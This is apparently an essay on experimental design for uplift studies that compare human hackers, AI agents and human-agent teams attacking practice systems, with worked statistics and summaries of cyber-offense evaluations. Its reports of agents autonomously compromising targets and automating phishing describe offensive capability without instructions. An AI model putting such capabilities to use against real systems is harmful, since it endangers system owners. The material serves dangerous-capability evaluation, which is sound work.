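# Within-subject and between-subject designs for comparing human hackers, AI agents and human-agent teams

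## The three conditions and the ways to assign people to them

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. When the task is breaking into computer systems, an AI agent can also attempt it without a person. An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the output and chooses the next step itself. A full trial therefore compares a person alone, an agent alone, and the two working together.

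A hypothetical trial with 24 operators is small enough that every design choice can be worked through by hand. The operators are people with some hacking skill who have agreed to take part. The two practice targets, X and Y, are systems that the researchers built for the trial and keep isolated from real networks. An attempt lasts at most four hours and succeeds only if the target is fully compromised in that time, so partial progress scores zero.

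In the solo condition, an operator attacks a target using a search engine, documentation and the usual software, but no AI agent. In the agent-alone condition, the agent attacks the same target under the same time limit without human direction. In the team condition, the operator directs the agent. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, treat these three conditions as the minimum for a study of harmful capabilities. They let solo participants keep their ordinary tools because removing them would make the AI look more useful than it is. The agent-alone condition guards against crediting the team with a result that the agent produced and the human merely passed on.

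### Augmentation and synergy

Let mu_H, mu_A and mu_T stand for the true mean outcomes of the solo, agent-alone and team conditions. With a success-or-failure outcome these are success rates, averaged here over the two targets. Two differences between them matter:

augmentation = mu_T − mu_H

synergy = mu_T − max(mu_H, mu_A)

Augmentation is how much better a team does than the person alone. Synergy is how much better it does than the person or the agent alone, whichever is better. Suppose operators alone succeed 30% of the time, the agent alone 60% and teams 50%. Augmentation is then +20 percentage points and synergy is −10, so the agent helps the operators but would do better without them. A government worried about what hackers will do with the agent needs to know augmentation, while anyone deciding whether a person should steer the agent at all needs to know synergy.

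Real experiments produce this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe one in which people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%: augmentation of 14 points, synergy of −4. The same experimenters used an equally accurate AI to classify pictures of birds. People alone scored 81% there and the combination 90%, so both differences came to +9. (Across the 106 experiments in that meta-analysis, combinations on average beat people alone but not the better of the two.)

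Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define the same distinction formally. Synergy requires the joint decision to be right more often than both the human's and the machine's, while augmentation requires only that it be right more often than the human's. They prove that, for yes-or-no judgments, synergy depends on each side's ability to catch the other's errors. Their definition carries over directly to a four-hour intrusion, but their theorems do not, because an intrusion is a long chain of choices rather than one judgment.

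Some studies report ratios instead. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, uplift is team performance divided by solo performance, and the synergy ratio is team performance divided by that of the better single performer. The figures above give an uplift of 1.67 and a synergy ratio of 0.83. Ratios and differences always show the same direction of change, but they can rank gains differently: a rise from 1 success in 24 to 5 is a fivefold uplift and a difference of 17 percentage points, while a rise from 12 to 20 is a 1.67-fold uplift and a difference of 33. If no solo operator succeeds, the uplift ratio becomes infinite, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats as a sign of a wholly new capability. The definitions here use differences because they stay finite in that case and make it easier to trace how a second attempt distorts a result.

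However, averaging over targets can hide differences in which targets agents and humans handle well. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports how autonomous agents performed on the challenges of a live hacking contest. On one cryptography challenge, 75% of the agents succeeded, against about 51% of the human teams, while in reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) the agents' solve rate was about 10 points below the humans'. If the agent compromises X 90% of the time and Y 30%, and operators manage 10% and 50%, the averages are still 60% and 30%. But sending the agent to X and a lone operator to Y would succeed 70% of the time without any teamwork. A team success rate of 65% would count as +5 points of synergy but be worse than that division of labour. A trial should therefore report success rates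 for each target as well as the average.

### Who asks for the comparison

AI developers have made promises that can be checked only by comparison with people working without AI. OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and Google to track assistance with high-impact cyberattacks. Assistance is counterfactual if it gets people further than they would have got without the model. Red-teaming, in which testers try to coax harmful output from a model, usually stops once the output appears, so it doesn't show how far the same person would have got with a search engine.

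*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies, and reports that governments, developers and international consortia are interested in such studies. Fifteen of the studies were randomised trials that compared people with and without access to a language model. The median sample was 110 people, and the smallest had fewer than 20. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a 157-person cybersecurity trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned the research organisation RAND to run.

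The term "augmentation" avoids the ambiguity of "uplift". According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some bodies use "uplift" for any gain in human performance, others use it only for help with doing harm, and OpenAI has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another.

### Why the agent-alone condition is different

An operator who has attacked target X cannot face it again as a newcomer, but researchers can reset an agent by deleting its working files and conversation history and restarting it. The agent-alone condition therefore has no participants and no problem of order. Researchers instead repeat and count runs, where a run is one fresh start of the agent against one target.

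Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, show what this means for the statistics. They gave nine AI models two compiled programs to reverse engineer, the same two that 48 people had worked on in an earlier study, *Decompiling the Synergy*. Each model tackled each program five times, 90 runs in all. The researchers set the models to behave as predictably as possible and still repeated every run, since one run says nothing about how much results vary. They then asked whether each agent's average score fell more than one point, out of seven, below that of the best human analysts. The uncertainty in such a comparison has two separate sources:

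variance of the difference = s_A² / n_A + s_H² / n_H

Here s_A² is the variance between runs of one agent and n_A is the number of runs; s_H² is the variance between people and n_H is the number of people. Extra agent runs shrink only the first term. In the example trial, an agent with a 60% success rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points after ten runs and about 3.5 after 200. The extra runs require computing time but no operators. They don't reduce the uncertainty in mu_H or mu_T, and 200 runs of one agent on X and Y provide no evidence about other agents or other targets.

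Agents are easy to restart, but each agent run should be compared with a single attempt in the other conditions, on the same target and with the same time limit. Tang and colleagues allowed each agent up to three attempts at a challenge, with a larger budget each time, and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked. That rule is reasonable for a contest, but it would distort the synergy estimate in the example trial. An agent that compromises a target in 60% of independent runs will do so at least once in three runs about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). If teams have one four-hour attempt and succeed in 50%, the agent's two extra tries alone lower synergy from −10 points to −44.

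Unlike an agent-alone run, a team attempt has a human participant. Researchers can clear the agent's memory between team sessions, but the operator still remembers earlier ones. So the choice between using each person once or twice applies only to the solo and team conditions, regardless of which one the agent-alone runs are later compared with.

### Using each operator once or twice

In a between-subject design, also known as a parallel design, each operator works in only one condition. The researchers might draw lots to assign 12 of the 24 operators to the solo condition and 12 to the team condition, with half of each group on X and half on Y. Aguirre and colleagues likewise gave half their participants access to AI and withheld it from the rest. Augmentation is then the difference between two groups of different people, so if the stronger hackers end up in the team group, their skill looks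 like help from the agent.

In a within-subject design, each operator works in both conditions, solo and with the agent, and the researchers compare that person's two results. For example, an operator might attack target X solo on Monday and target Y with the agent on Thursday. The second attempt needs a different target because the operator may already know the first target's exploit path, the chain of weaknesses and steps that leads to compromise.

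A crossover is a within-subject design in which the order of conditions is random. For example, twelve operators work solo and then in a team, and another twelve do the reverse. Each order is called a sequence, and each attempt is called a period. These terms come from medicine. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that patients take treatments A and B in a random order and each patient serves as his or her own control.

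Software researchers already use crossovers to study AI assistance. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), one group inspected a requirements document without ChatGPT while another used it. A week later, the groups swapped conditions and inspected a different document. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a longer crossover on repairing security flaws. Participants will fix four pieces of vulnerable code, alternating between working manually and working with a language model. The two groups will alternate in opposite order, so that each piece of code is repaired under both conditions.

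### Period effects and carryover

The difference between a first and a second attempt has two parts. One is the period effect, pi, which is the change in performance at the second attempt that occurs whatever the first condition was. Operators may have got used to the four-hour limit and the way the laboratory's machines respond, or they may be tired. *Principles and Guidelines* lists both general practice and familiarity with the test format among the things researchers can mistake for an effect of AI.

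Carryover is the further change that depends on which condition came first. lambda_H is the extra change in the second attempt caused by having first worked solo, and lambda_T is the extra change caused by having first worked with the agent. An operator who watches the agent run an unfamiliar check on X and then tries it by hand on Y adds to lambda_T. An operator who spends four hours alone on X and learns which questions are worth asking an agent adds to lambda_H. Either term can be negative. For example, an operator who lets the agent do everything on Monday may be out of practice when working solo on Thursday, which would lower lambda_T.

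The two sequences and two periods make four cells, each with its own expected success rate:

| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solo then team | mu_H | mu_T + pi + lambda_H |
| Team then solo | mu_T | mu_H + pi + lambda_T |

Assuming no carryover, a period effect of +10 points, and the success rates used earlier, operators in the first sequence succeed 30% of the time solo and then 60% in a team, an apparent augmentation of 30 points. Those in the second sequence succeed 50% of the time in a team and then 40% solo, an apparent augmentation of 10 points. The average is 20 points, the true value. If all 24 operators had worked solo first, the estimate would have been 30 points, with 10 points of practice counted as a benefit of the agent. *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* gives avoiding this confounding by period effects as the reason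 for randomising people to sequences.

If there is also carryover from the team condition, with lambda_T at +15 points, operators who worked with the agent first succeed alone 55% of the time, compared with a true solo rate of 30%. No cell in the other sequence has a matching error to offset this. Balanced assignment removes a practice gain that both groups share, but not what participants learned only from the language model, although Biolo and colleagues write that theirs neutralises carryover as well as learning. Two of their other precautions are more directly relevant to carryover. No two pieces of code need the same kind of fix, and participants reach the model through a service that keeps no history, which clears the model's memory but not the participants'.

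Carryover is often easier to handle in medical trials. When A is a drug and B a placebo, only patients who take the drug first are likely to carry an effect into the second period, and a long enough washout, a gap with no treatment, may let it fade. In the example trial, both sequences are open to carryover because operators also learn from four hours of unaided hacking, and what they learn may not wear off in a week. A between-subject trial has no second period, so neither pi nor either lambda can affect its results.

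## How many operators each assignment plan needs

A between-subject trial avoids the distortions that come with a second attempt but needs more operators, and people who can break into computer systems are hard to recruit. The number of extra operators depends on how many attempts each person makes and how well a person's result in one attempt predicts their result in another.

### Four plans

With parallel groups, each operator makes one attempt, so the 24 operators in the example trial spend at most 96 hours attacking. One target would be enough, although using two would make the result depend less on the quirks of a single system.

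A baseline plan starts every operator with a solo attempt. The researchers then randomly assign each operator to attack a second target, either solo again or with the agent. They compare the conditions using only the second attempts, and use the first to measure how good each operator already was. This doubles the hours, but nobody works solo after working with the agent, so lambda_T cannot arise.

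A crossover also takes two attempts and two targets per operator, but both attempts count towards the comparison, one in each condition.

The fourth plan replaces long attempts with many short tasks, and the researchers randomly decide for each task whether the operator may use the agent. The evaluation group METR randomised software developers' tasks this way in 2025. This plan needs few people but many targets, since ten tasks per operator require ten systems with different exploit paths. The tasks also have to be short, and half an hour is long enough to test whether an operator recognises a weakness, but not whether they can chain several together over an afternoon.

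### The variance of estimated augmentation

Repeating a trial with new operators would give a different estimate of augmentation. The variance of the estimate measures how much it would vary across such repeats, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. Let N be the total number of operators, s² the variance of a single attempt's outcome, and r the correlation between one operator's two attempts. Assume s² is the same in both conditions and both periods, and there is no carryover.

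With parallel groups, each group has N/2 people, so the variance of its average is s²/(N/2), or 2s²/N. The groups consist of different people, so their variances add up:

parallel groups: 4s² / N

In the baseline plan, the researchers can subtract from each second result some multiple b of the same operator's first result. What remains has a variance of s²(1 + b² − 2br), which is smallest when b equals r and is then s²(1 − r²). Putting this in place of s² gives:

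solo baseline: 4s²(1 − r²) / N

Subtracting the full first result (b = 1), as in a simple before-and-after comparison, leaves a variance of 2s²(1 − r). When r is below 0.5, this is a higher variance than ignoring the baseline would give.

In a crossover, each operator has a difference, team result minus solo result, with a variance of s² + s² − 2rs², or 2s²(1 − r). The researchers average these differences within each sequence and then take the midpoint of the two averages, so that the period effect cancels. With equal numbers in both sequences, the result is:

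crossover: 2s²(1 − r) / N

Shi and Ye (2024), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, make the same comparison for medical trials. A crossover needs (1 − r)/2 times as many participants as parallel groups for the same precision, which is at most half if r is not negative. The half comes from using each person in both conditions, and the factor of 1 − r comes from comparing people with themselves, which removes lasting differences in skill. If r is zero, a crossover still needs half as many operators as parallel groups, but the same number of attempts.

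### A worked case

For a pass-or-fail outcome, s² can be at most 0.25, its value when half of all attempts succeed. If the researchers want a standard error of 0.10 (10 percentage points), the variance must be 0.01. Parallel groups then need 4 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 100 operators, whatever r is. With r at 0.5, the baseline plan needs 100 × 0.75 = 75 operators, and the crossover needs 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 25. The table repeats the calculation with r at 0.2.

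| Plan | Operators (r = 0.5) | Attempts (r = 0.5) | Operators (r = 0.2) | Attempts (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel groups | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Solo baseline | 75 | 150 | 96 | 192 |
| Crossover | 25 | 50 | 40 | 80 |

At four hours per attempt, the first two columns work out to 400, 600 and 200 hours. The crossover needs the least on both counts if there is no carryover, but enough carryover eliminates the saving.

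The baseline plan looks poor if the baseline is a full attempt. It saves 25 people but adds 200 hours when r is 0.5, and saves four people but adds 368 hours when r is 0.2. If a half-hour skills test predicted the outcome equally well (r = 0.5), 75 operators would need about 338 hours in total, fewer hours than parallel groups need. A short test also gives operators less chance to learn something that affects the real attempt.

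If operators are going to make two full attempts anyway, the researchers could keep each person in one condition for both and average the two results. Guo and Deng (2015) analyse this option for experiments on Microsoft's web users in *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment*. In the notation used here, their formula for the variance is 2s²(1 + r)/N. The plan needs 75 operators when r is 0.5, the same as the baseline plan, but only 60 when r is 0.2, because a second result contains more new information when r is low. Operators never switch conditions, but they may still learn more from two sessions with an agent than from two without one.

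With a standard error of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 20 points either way, so a true augmentation of 20 points, as in the example trial, would reach statistical significance only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, researchers would need roughly twice as many operators: 196 in parallel groups, 147 with a baseline and 49 in a crossover, if r is 0.5. The 24 operators in the example trial would give standard errors of about 20, 18 and 10 points respectively.

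### Why one pass-or-fail result predicts another poorly

An r of 0.5 is optimistic for single attempts that either succeed or fail. Suppose each operator has a personal probability of success, p, which is the same in both attempts, and everything else is luck. The two results then have only p in common, and

r = variance of p between operators / [average p × (1 − average p)]

If half the operators succeed 30% of the time and the other half 70%, the variance of p is 0.04 and r is 0.04/0.25, or 0.16. This is a large difference in skill, but a single attempt is a poor measure of it, because the better operators still fail three times in ten. For r to be close to 0.5, half the operators would have to succeed 15% of the time and half 85%. A pass-or-fail score also leaves out partial progress, so an operator who never found a way in gets the same zero as one who ran out of time a single command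 short of full control.

In a crossover, r may be lower still, because the two attempts are on different targets, which may call on different skills, and because the agent may reduce the differences between people. *Decompiling the Synergy* scored how well participants understood a program and divided the score by the minutes they had spent on it. Help from a language model raised novices' average rate from 0.04 points per minute to 0.07, about the level of the experts, who gained little from the model. If an agent brings weak operators up to the level of strong ones, solo results do little to predict who will do well in a team.

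Finer scores, such as the number of stages completed, usually correlate better. So do averages over several tasks. If r is 0.16 for single tasks, averages of five tasks correlate at about 0.49. In web experiments, which benefit from this kind of averaging, Guo and Deng report that adjusting for users' earlier behaviour reduced the variance in the number of searches per user by 40–50%, which implies an r of between about 0.63 and 0.71. However, a finer score changes what the trial measures. An agent might help people through the early stages without helping anyone take over a system.

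### Many small tasks

If each of N operators does k small tasks, half of them in each condition, the variance of estimated augmentation is

many small tasks: 4s²(1 − r) / (kN)

With two tasks each, this is the crossover formula. The formula sets the total number of tasks, kN, which is 50 if r is 0.5 and 80 if r is 0.2, as in a crossover. But the researchers could now get 50 attempts from five operators doing ten tasks each. If a task takes half an hour, that is 25 hours of attack time instead of 200.

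However, the formula holds only if the agent helps every operator equally. If augmentation varies between operators with a standard deviation of 20 points, using five operators adds 0.04/5, or 0.008, to the variance of 0.01 and raises the standard error from 10 points to about 13. Only recruiting more operators would reduce this added variance, because it doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

Hacking contests suit this plan because they already consist of many short puzzles. *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025) describes an experiment at two international events, although it tested a defensive trick and not AI. Each participant got six challenges, two of which contained defences meant to exploit a bias in the attacker's judgement. The experimenters used two pairs of challenges, each with versions with and without the trick, and spread the versions evenly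 across participants.

### What only repeated measurement can show

Parallel groups can show that 30% of operators succeed alone and 50% succeed in a team, but not how many individuals do better with the agent. The 20-point augmentation could arise because 20% of operators fail alone and succeed with the agent, and nobody does the reverse. It could also arise because 50% fail alone and succeed with the agent, while 30% succeed alone and fail with it. In the second case, everyone who can succeed alone fails with the agent, which matters when deciding which operators should have one.

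In a crossover, each operator has both a solo and a team result, so researchers can calculate the share of operators who did better in the team. Adding more operators to parallel groups would not reveal this share, because each operator there has only one result.

But one attempt in each condition can't show whether an operator benefited from the agent, because the result may have changed by chance. If every operator had a 50% chance of success in both conditions, 25% would fail alone and succeed in a team, and another 25% would do the opposite. To separate benefit from luck, researchers need several attempts per person in each condition, or an outcome that depends less on chance. The count is also of little use unless the period effect is small or balanced between the two sequences.

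### What offensive-security studies have done

The 157-person trial by Aguirre and colleagues used parallel groups and ran from September 2025 to January 2026, with AI models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up a complete operation. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for more technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated effects of AI on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

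The formula for parallel groups suggests why. If completion rates were near 50%, the standard error for all 157 people would be 8 points. If half of them were novices, the standard error for novices alone would be about 11 points, and a gain of 18 points would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero. A crossover could have matched the precision of the whole trial with about 39 people if r were 0.5, or 63 if r were 0.2. But participants had eight hours for the harder chains (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*), so a crossover would have needed a second session of that length and a second set of chains.

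Sperisen and colleagues retested the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. The original targets therefore can't be used to measure synergy with such an agent, because if it always succeeds, mu_A is 100% and no team can beat it, however many operators take part. The models people used in the trial were also out of date within months of its end, which is a drawback of slow recruitment.

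*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) covers all three conditions, but for phishing emails. Its 101 participants received the emails and were split into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails with a human involved. Synergy was therefore +2 points. With about 25 people per group, the standard error of that difference is around 14 points, so the experiment cannot distinguish a small synergy from a substantial positive or negative one. More recipients would reduce this error but would not show how other human attackers would do.

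Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested humans alone and agents alone, but not human-agent teams. They asked ten professionals to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines, under safeguards agreed with the university. They also ran several agents, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, which ran for 16 hours but was scored only on the first ten. Scores depended on how difficult and how serious the weaknesses found were. The better version of ARTEMIS scored 95, beating nine of the ten professionals, and the other scored 53.

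The professionals' scores ranged from 25 to 111, with an average of 61 and a standard deviation of 28. If Lin and colleagues had recruited ten more professionals to work with an agent, the standard error of augmentation would have been about 13 points, a fifth of the average score. If the original ten had instead worked in both conditions, the standard error would have been about 9 points, assuming r = 0.5, but the study would have needed a second network of similar size and difficulty. Each professional received $2,000, or up to $200 an hour. At that rate, the operators in the worked case (r = 0.5) would cost $80,000 in parallel groups, $120,000 with a baseline and $40,000 in a crossover.

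NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in November 2025, had far more participants but no random assignment. Hack The Box, the contest's organiser, sells hacking practice and training and describes the results in *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*. Teams entered as human-only teams or as AI teams, in which people supervised agents, and all faced the same 36 challenges. Of the 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge, 441 (46%) solved one or more, compared with 87 of the 120 AI teams (about 73%).

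The standard error of that 26-point gap is about 4 points, but it covers only chance variation. Teams that chose to enter with agents may have been more experienced, more motivated or better equipped than the rest, and adding more self-selected teams would not remove such a difference. Hack The Box, which calls the contest a controlled comparison, controlled the challenges and the time limit but not who worked with AI. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio of AI to human solve rates fell from 3.2 to 1.69, and the best human team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. These results could mean that agents help experts less, or they could reflect who entered each category. The speed results are also unclear. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 1.4 times as fast among teams that solved a challenge, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against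 human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average.

### Studies that used the same people twice

Few published security studies have had the same people work with and without AI, and fewer still concern attacks. *Decompiling the Synergy* is a true crossover. Each of its 48 participants, half novices and half experts, analysed two compiled programs in random order, and the researchers switched off the language model for one program, chosen at random. The participants spent 109 hours on the programs in total, a little over two hours each, and each received $50 for finishing both. They had to explain in writing how an attacker could read a secret file, but could not run the programs or carry out the attack.

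The researchers then analysed the results with tests meant for two separate groups of people, which lost some of the precision gained from the crossover. Such a test uses 48 results with the model and 48 without, but omits the factor of 1 − r. If r is 0.5, the calculated standard error is about 41% too large. This makes the significant gain for novices more convincing, but the lack of a significant gain for experts less convincing, because a paired analysis might have detected a smaller effect.

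Other studies of this kind concern defence. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 developers wrote security-related code for one task with the coding assistant Copilot and for a different task without it, and the experimenters varied which came first. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people identify phishing emails and 24 people identify network intrusions, both alone and with a language model. The researchers randomised the order for the emails, but had everyone work alone first on the intrusions, which were harder, to avoid tiring or confusing people. Each person judged only three emails or two samples of network traffic per condition, so individual scores must have depended heavily on luck.

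*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study to the example trial because its participants tried to take over whole systems, and it also used a fixed order. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them security experts, attacked one practice machine for an hour with a search engine. After a break of five to ten minutes, they attacked another for an hour with a search engine and the language model Llama 3 405B. The model was a chatbot, not an agent, so participants copied text between it and their own tools. Half of the experts and half of the non-experts started with one machine, and the rest started with the other.

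Recruitment was slow even inside a large technology company. Of 141 volunteers, 97 were eligible, 85 were scheduled for a session and 62 completed both hours. At that completion rate, getting 25 complete pairs of attempts would require scheduling about 35 people.

No novice gained full control of either machine, so a pass-or-fail outcome would have scored all 31 novices zero on both. Wan and colleagues instead counted how many of four phases each person completed, from scanning the network to gaining full control. Novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, a rise of 22%, while experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither change was statistically significant. Because everyone used the model second, the difference between the two hours equals augmentation plus pi plus lambda_H. A larger sample would have measured that sum more precisely but would not have separated its terms.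 Wan and colleagues list techniques learned in the first hour and time pressure in the second among the possible explanations.

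## What operators carry from one attempt to the next

Operators carry more than technique out of a first attempt. They may have worked out how the researchers name accounts, learned what the agent is bad at, or lost heart after four fruitless hours. These effects can help or hurt the second attempt, and many of them occur in only one of the two sequences.

Greenwald's *Within-Subjects Designs* (1976) divides such effects into practice, sensitization and carry-over. Practice corresponds roughly to pi, and carry-over to the two lambdas. Sensitization occurs when people notice the contrast between treatments and start responding to what they think the experiment is about. Hacking trials need finer categories, because carry-over includes both copying the agent's methods and coming to depend on the agent, which have opposite effects.

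### General practice

General practice is part of the period effect, but carryover of equal size in both sequences would change second-period success rates in the same way. Setting pi to 0 and both lambdas to +10 gives the same success rates as setting pi to +10 with no carryover. Crossover results can therefore reveal only the difference between lambda_H and lambda_T, not the amount common to both.

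Even general practice can have unequal effects. In one of Greenwald's examples, people follow a moving spot by hand while the researcher plays noise at three volumes. Varying the order of the volumes spreads practice evenly over them, but practice still affects the comparison if noise bothers practised people less than beginners. Likewise, a lesson may help a lone operator more than a team whose agent can already apply it. If four hours of practice add 15 points to a later solo attempt and only 5 to a later team attempt, pi is 5 and the other 10 points count as lambda_T, even though operators in both sequences learned the same things.

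### The target and its weaknesses

Knowledge of the target environment covers its layout, its accounts and the way its builders name things. The same researchers built both X and Y, so an operator who found backups on X in a folder called "archive" will probably look for that folder on Y. This helps in both sequences, but it may help a later solo attempt more, since an agent can list every folder in seconds anyway. In the logs, an operator tries an account name or folder from X before any output from Y has revealed it. (Files left on a target that nobody has reset are a separate problem, because they help whoever attacks it next.)

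An exploit path is specific to one target, and Tang and colleagues note that players can rarely reuse an exact solution from one hacking contest in another, but classes of weakness recur. An operator who broke into X with a password from a readable configuration file will check Y's configuration files early, which saves time if Y has the same class of weakness and wastes time if it doesn't. Researchers can use the logs to compare how long this operator took to test Y for that class with the times of operators who attacked Y first.

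At the success rates used earlier, 50% of operators who start in a team see a complete path through X, compared with 30% of those who start alone. But a lone operator typed every command that worked, while a team operator may have watched the agent's output scroll past, so it is hard to predict which group learns more about weaknesses.

### The agent's habits

As operators gain experience with an agent, they learn which subtasks to delegate, how much background a prompt needs and when to distrust an answer. In a crossover with two attempts, this knowledge has almost no effect, because operators who start with the agent then work without it, and those who start alone don't use it until their second attempt. In longer designs, such as many short tasks with and without the agent, it can raise team performance from task to task. Operators would gradually include more output from the target in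 their prompts, repeat failed requests less often and interrupt the agent sooner when it goes wrong.

Tang and colleagues recorded how players used AI during a 24-hour contest. The study had 41 participants, most of them undergraduates, and the researchers analysed 2,299 chat messages from 38 of them. Beforehand, 80% expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but players most often pasted in a whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this".

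Lower-scoring teams and players with little experience of AI delegated more to the assistant as the contest went on, moving from questions about a particular command to open ones about what to try next. Higher-scoring teams instead handed over whole challenges early on, perhaps to collect the easy points, and later split the work into smaller pieces. These changes may reflect learning, but the challenges left at the end of a contest also tend to be harder, and the players are more tired. Everyone in the study had the assistant, so the study can't show how the experience would have affected their work without it.

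Players also trusted AI less after the event. They expected it to solve fewer challenges than they had before, and only 44% still planned to use it in security work. Players who knew more about hacking lost more trust. Lower trust could improve later team attempts if operators check the agent's work more carefully, or harm them if operators ignore an agent that would have succeeded. Some of the distrust looks misplaced. Players complained that the assistant refused requests on safety grounds, but 91% of those refusals occurred in the logs of people new to AI. The best autonomous agents, which ran on the same family of models as the assistant, also outscored most human teams.

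Operators also differ in what they know before the trial starts. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, surveyed 29 people who had tried the challenges from the previous year's Austrian national contest. Only 10% used autonomous agents, and 31% had never integrated AI into their work. A trial that recruited people like these would mostly measure how they perform in their first hours with an agent.

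### Techniques copied from the agent

Operators who work with the agent first can copy its techniques when they later work alone. This copying raises lambda_T and has no counterpart in the solo-then-team sequence. It is probably the easiest kind of carryover to find in logs, because the operator's solo commands match the agent's earlier ones down to the order of the options, and operators who started alone rarely use those commands.

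However, people may not learn much by watching an AI work. Players in the contest study almost never rejected a command the AI suggested. They usually ran it immediately and pasted the result back, after a median of 23 seconds. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought such players were little more than an interface between the AI and the system. But one player with no hacking background kept asking the AI for information, used the answers in later requests, and finished with the second-highest score among complete beginners.

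Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured what people learn while an AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the unaided group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place. The reported 17% drop is in percentage points and equals about a quarter of the unaided group's score. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, and Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group did better because it had run into errors and fixed them alone.

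How participants used the assistant seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin sorted them into six patterns of use. In the three patterns that involved asking for explanations or thinking the problem through, average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, where participants left more of the work to the AI, averages ranged from 24% to 39%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and there were only 26 of them, or about four per pattern.

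Learning an unfamiliar tool under time pressure is a large part of hacking, so this experiment is more relevant to the example trial than most research on learning with AI. But its quiz tested understanding, and an operator can copy a command that works on Y without understanding it. The result suggests that operators who start in a team will learn less from X than those who start alone, but it doesn't show that they will do worse on Y than if they had never attempted X.

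Over a longer period, an agent may teach more. Schachner and Wachter also ran a study in which one of them, a computer science student new to hacking, attempted contest challenges with an agent for almost a year. They report that the agent made starting easier by providing an overview and structure, but raised problems of trust and dependency. With only one participant, they can't separate what the student learned from the agent from what the student would have learned anyway in a year of practice.

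### Reliance on the agent

Reliance on the agent affects only the team-then-solo sequence, where it lowers lambda_T. Besides being out of practice, operators may put less effort into working alone. Reliance might appear in the logs as long pauses, fewer approaches tried, web searches that describe the whole problem instead of one step, and giving up early.

Shi and Ye call it "behavioral carry-over" when a treatment changes how people act and the change outlasts the treatment. Their example is an HIV-prevention trial in which adolescent girls and young women used a monthly vaginal ring in one period and daily pills in the other. The ring needs no attention for a month, so participants who started with it might find the pills a burden and take them less reliably, and a washout period is unlikely to undo that habit.

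In several experiments, one group practised with AI and another practised without it, then both groups took a test unaided. If solo practice adds 15 points and practice with AI adds 5, the AI group ends up 10 points behind but has still improved. A deficit in the AI group therefore doesn't mean that operators in the team-then-solo sequence would perform below mu_H, their true solo rate without earlier practice.

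*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some with an ordinary version of GPT-4, some with a version that had safeguards for learning, and some with neither. After the researchers withdrew access, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had either version. The safeguards largely prevented this loss. Agents built for hacking are more like the ordinary version, because their purpose is to complete the task, not to teach it.

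After only minutes of working with AI, people can perform worse without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised online experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants worked on 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had been given GPT-5 solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the rest. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the gap was larger (76% against 89%), and people who had lost the AI skipped 8% of questions, compared with 1% for the others.

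Another of the experiments found an even larger gap on fractions, 57% against 74%, but Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed many weak participants from the unaided group, while the AI helped similar participants pass. The largest experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone before introducing the AI.

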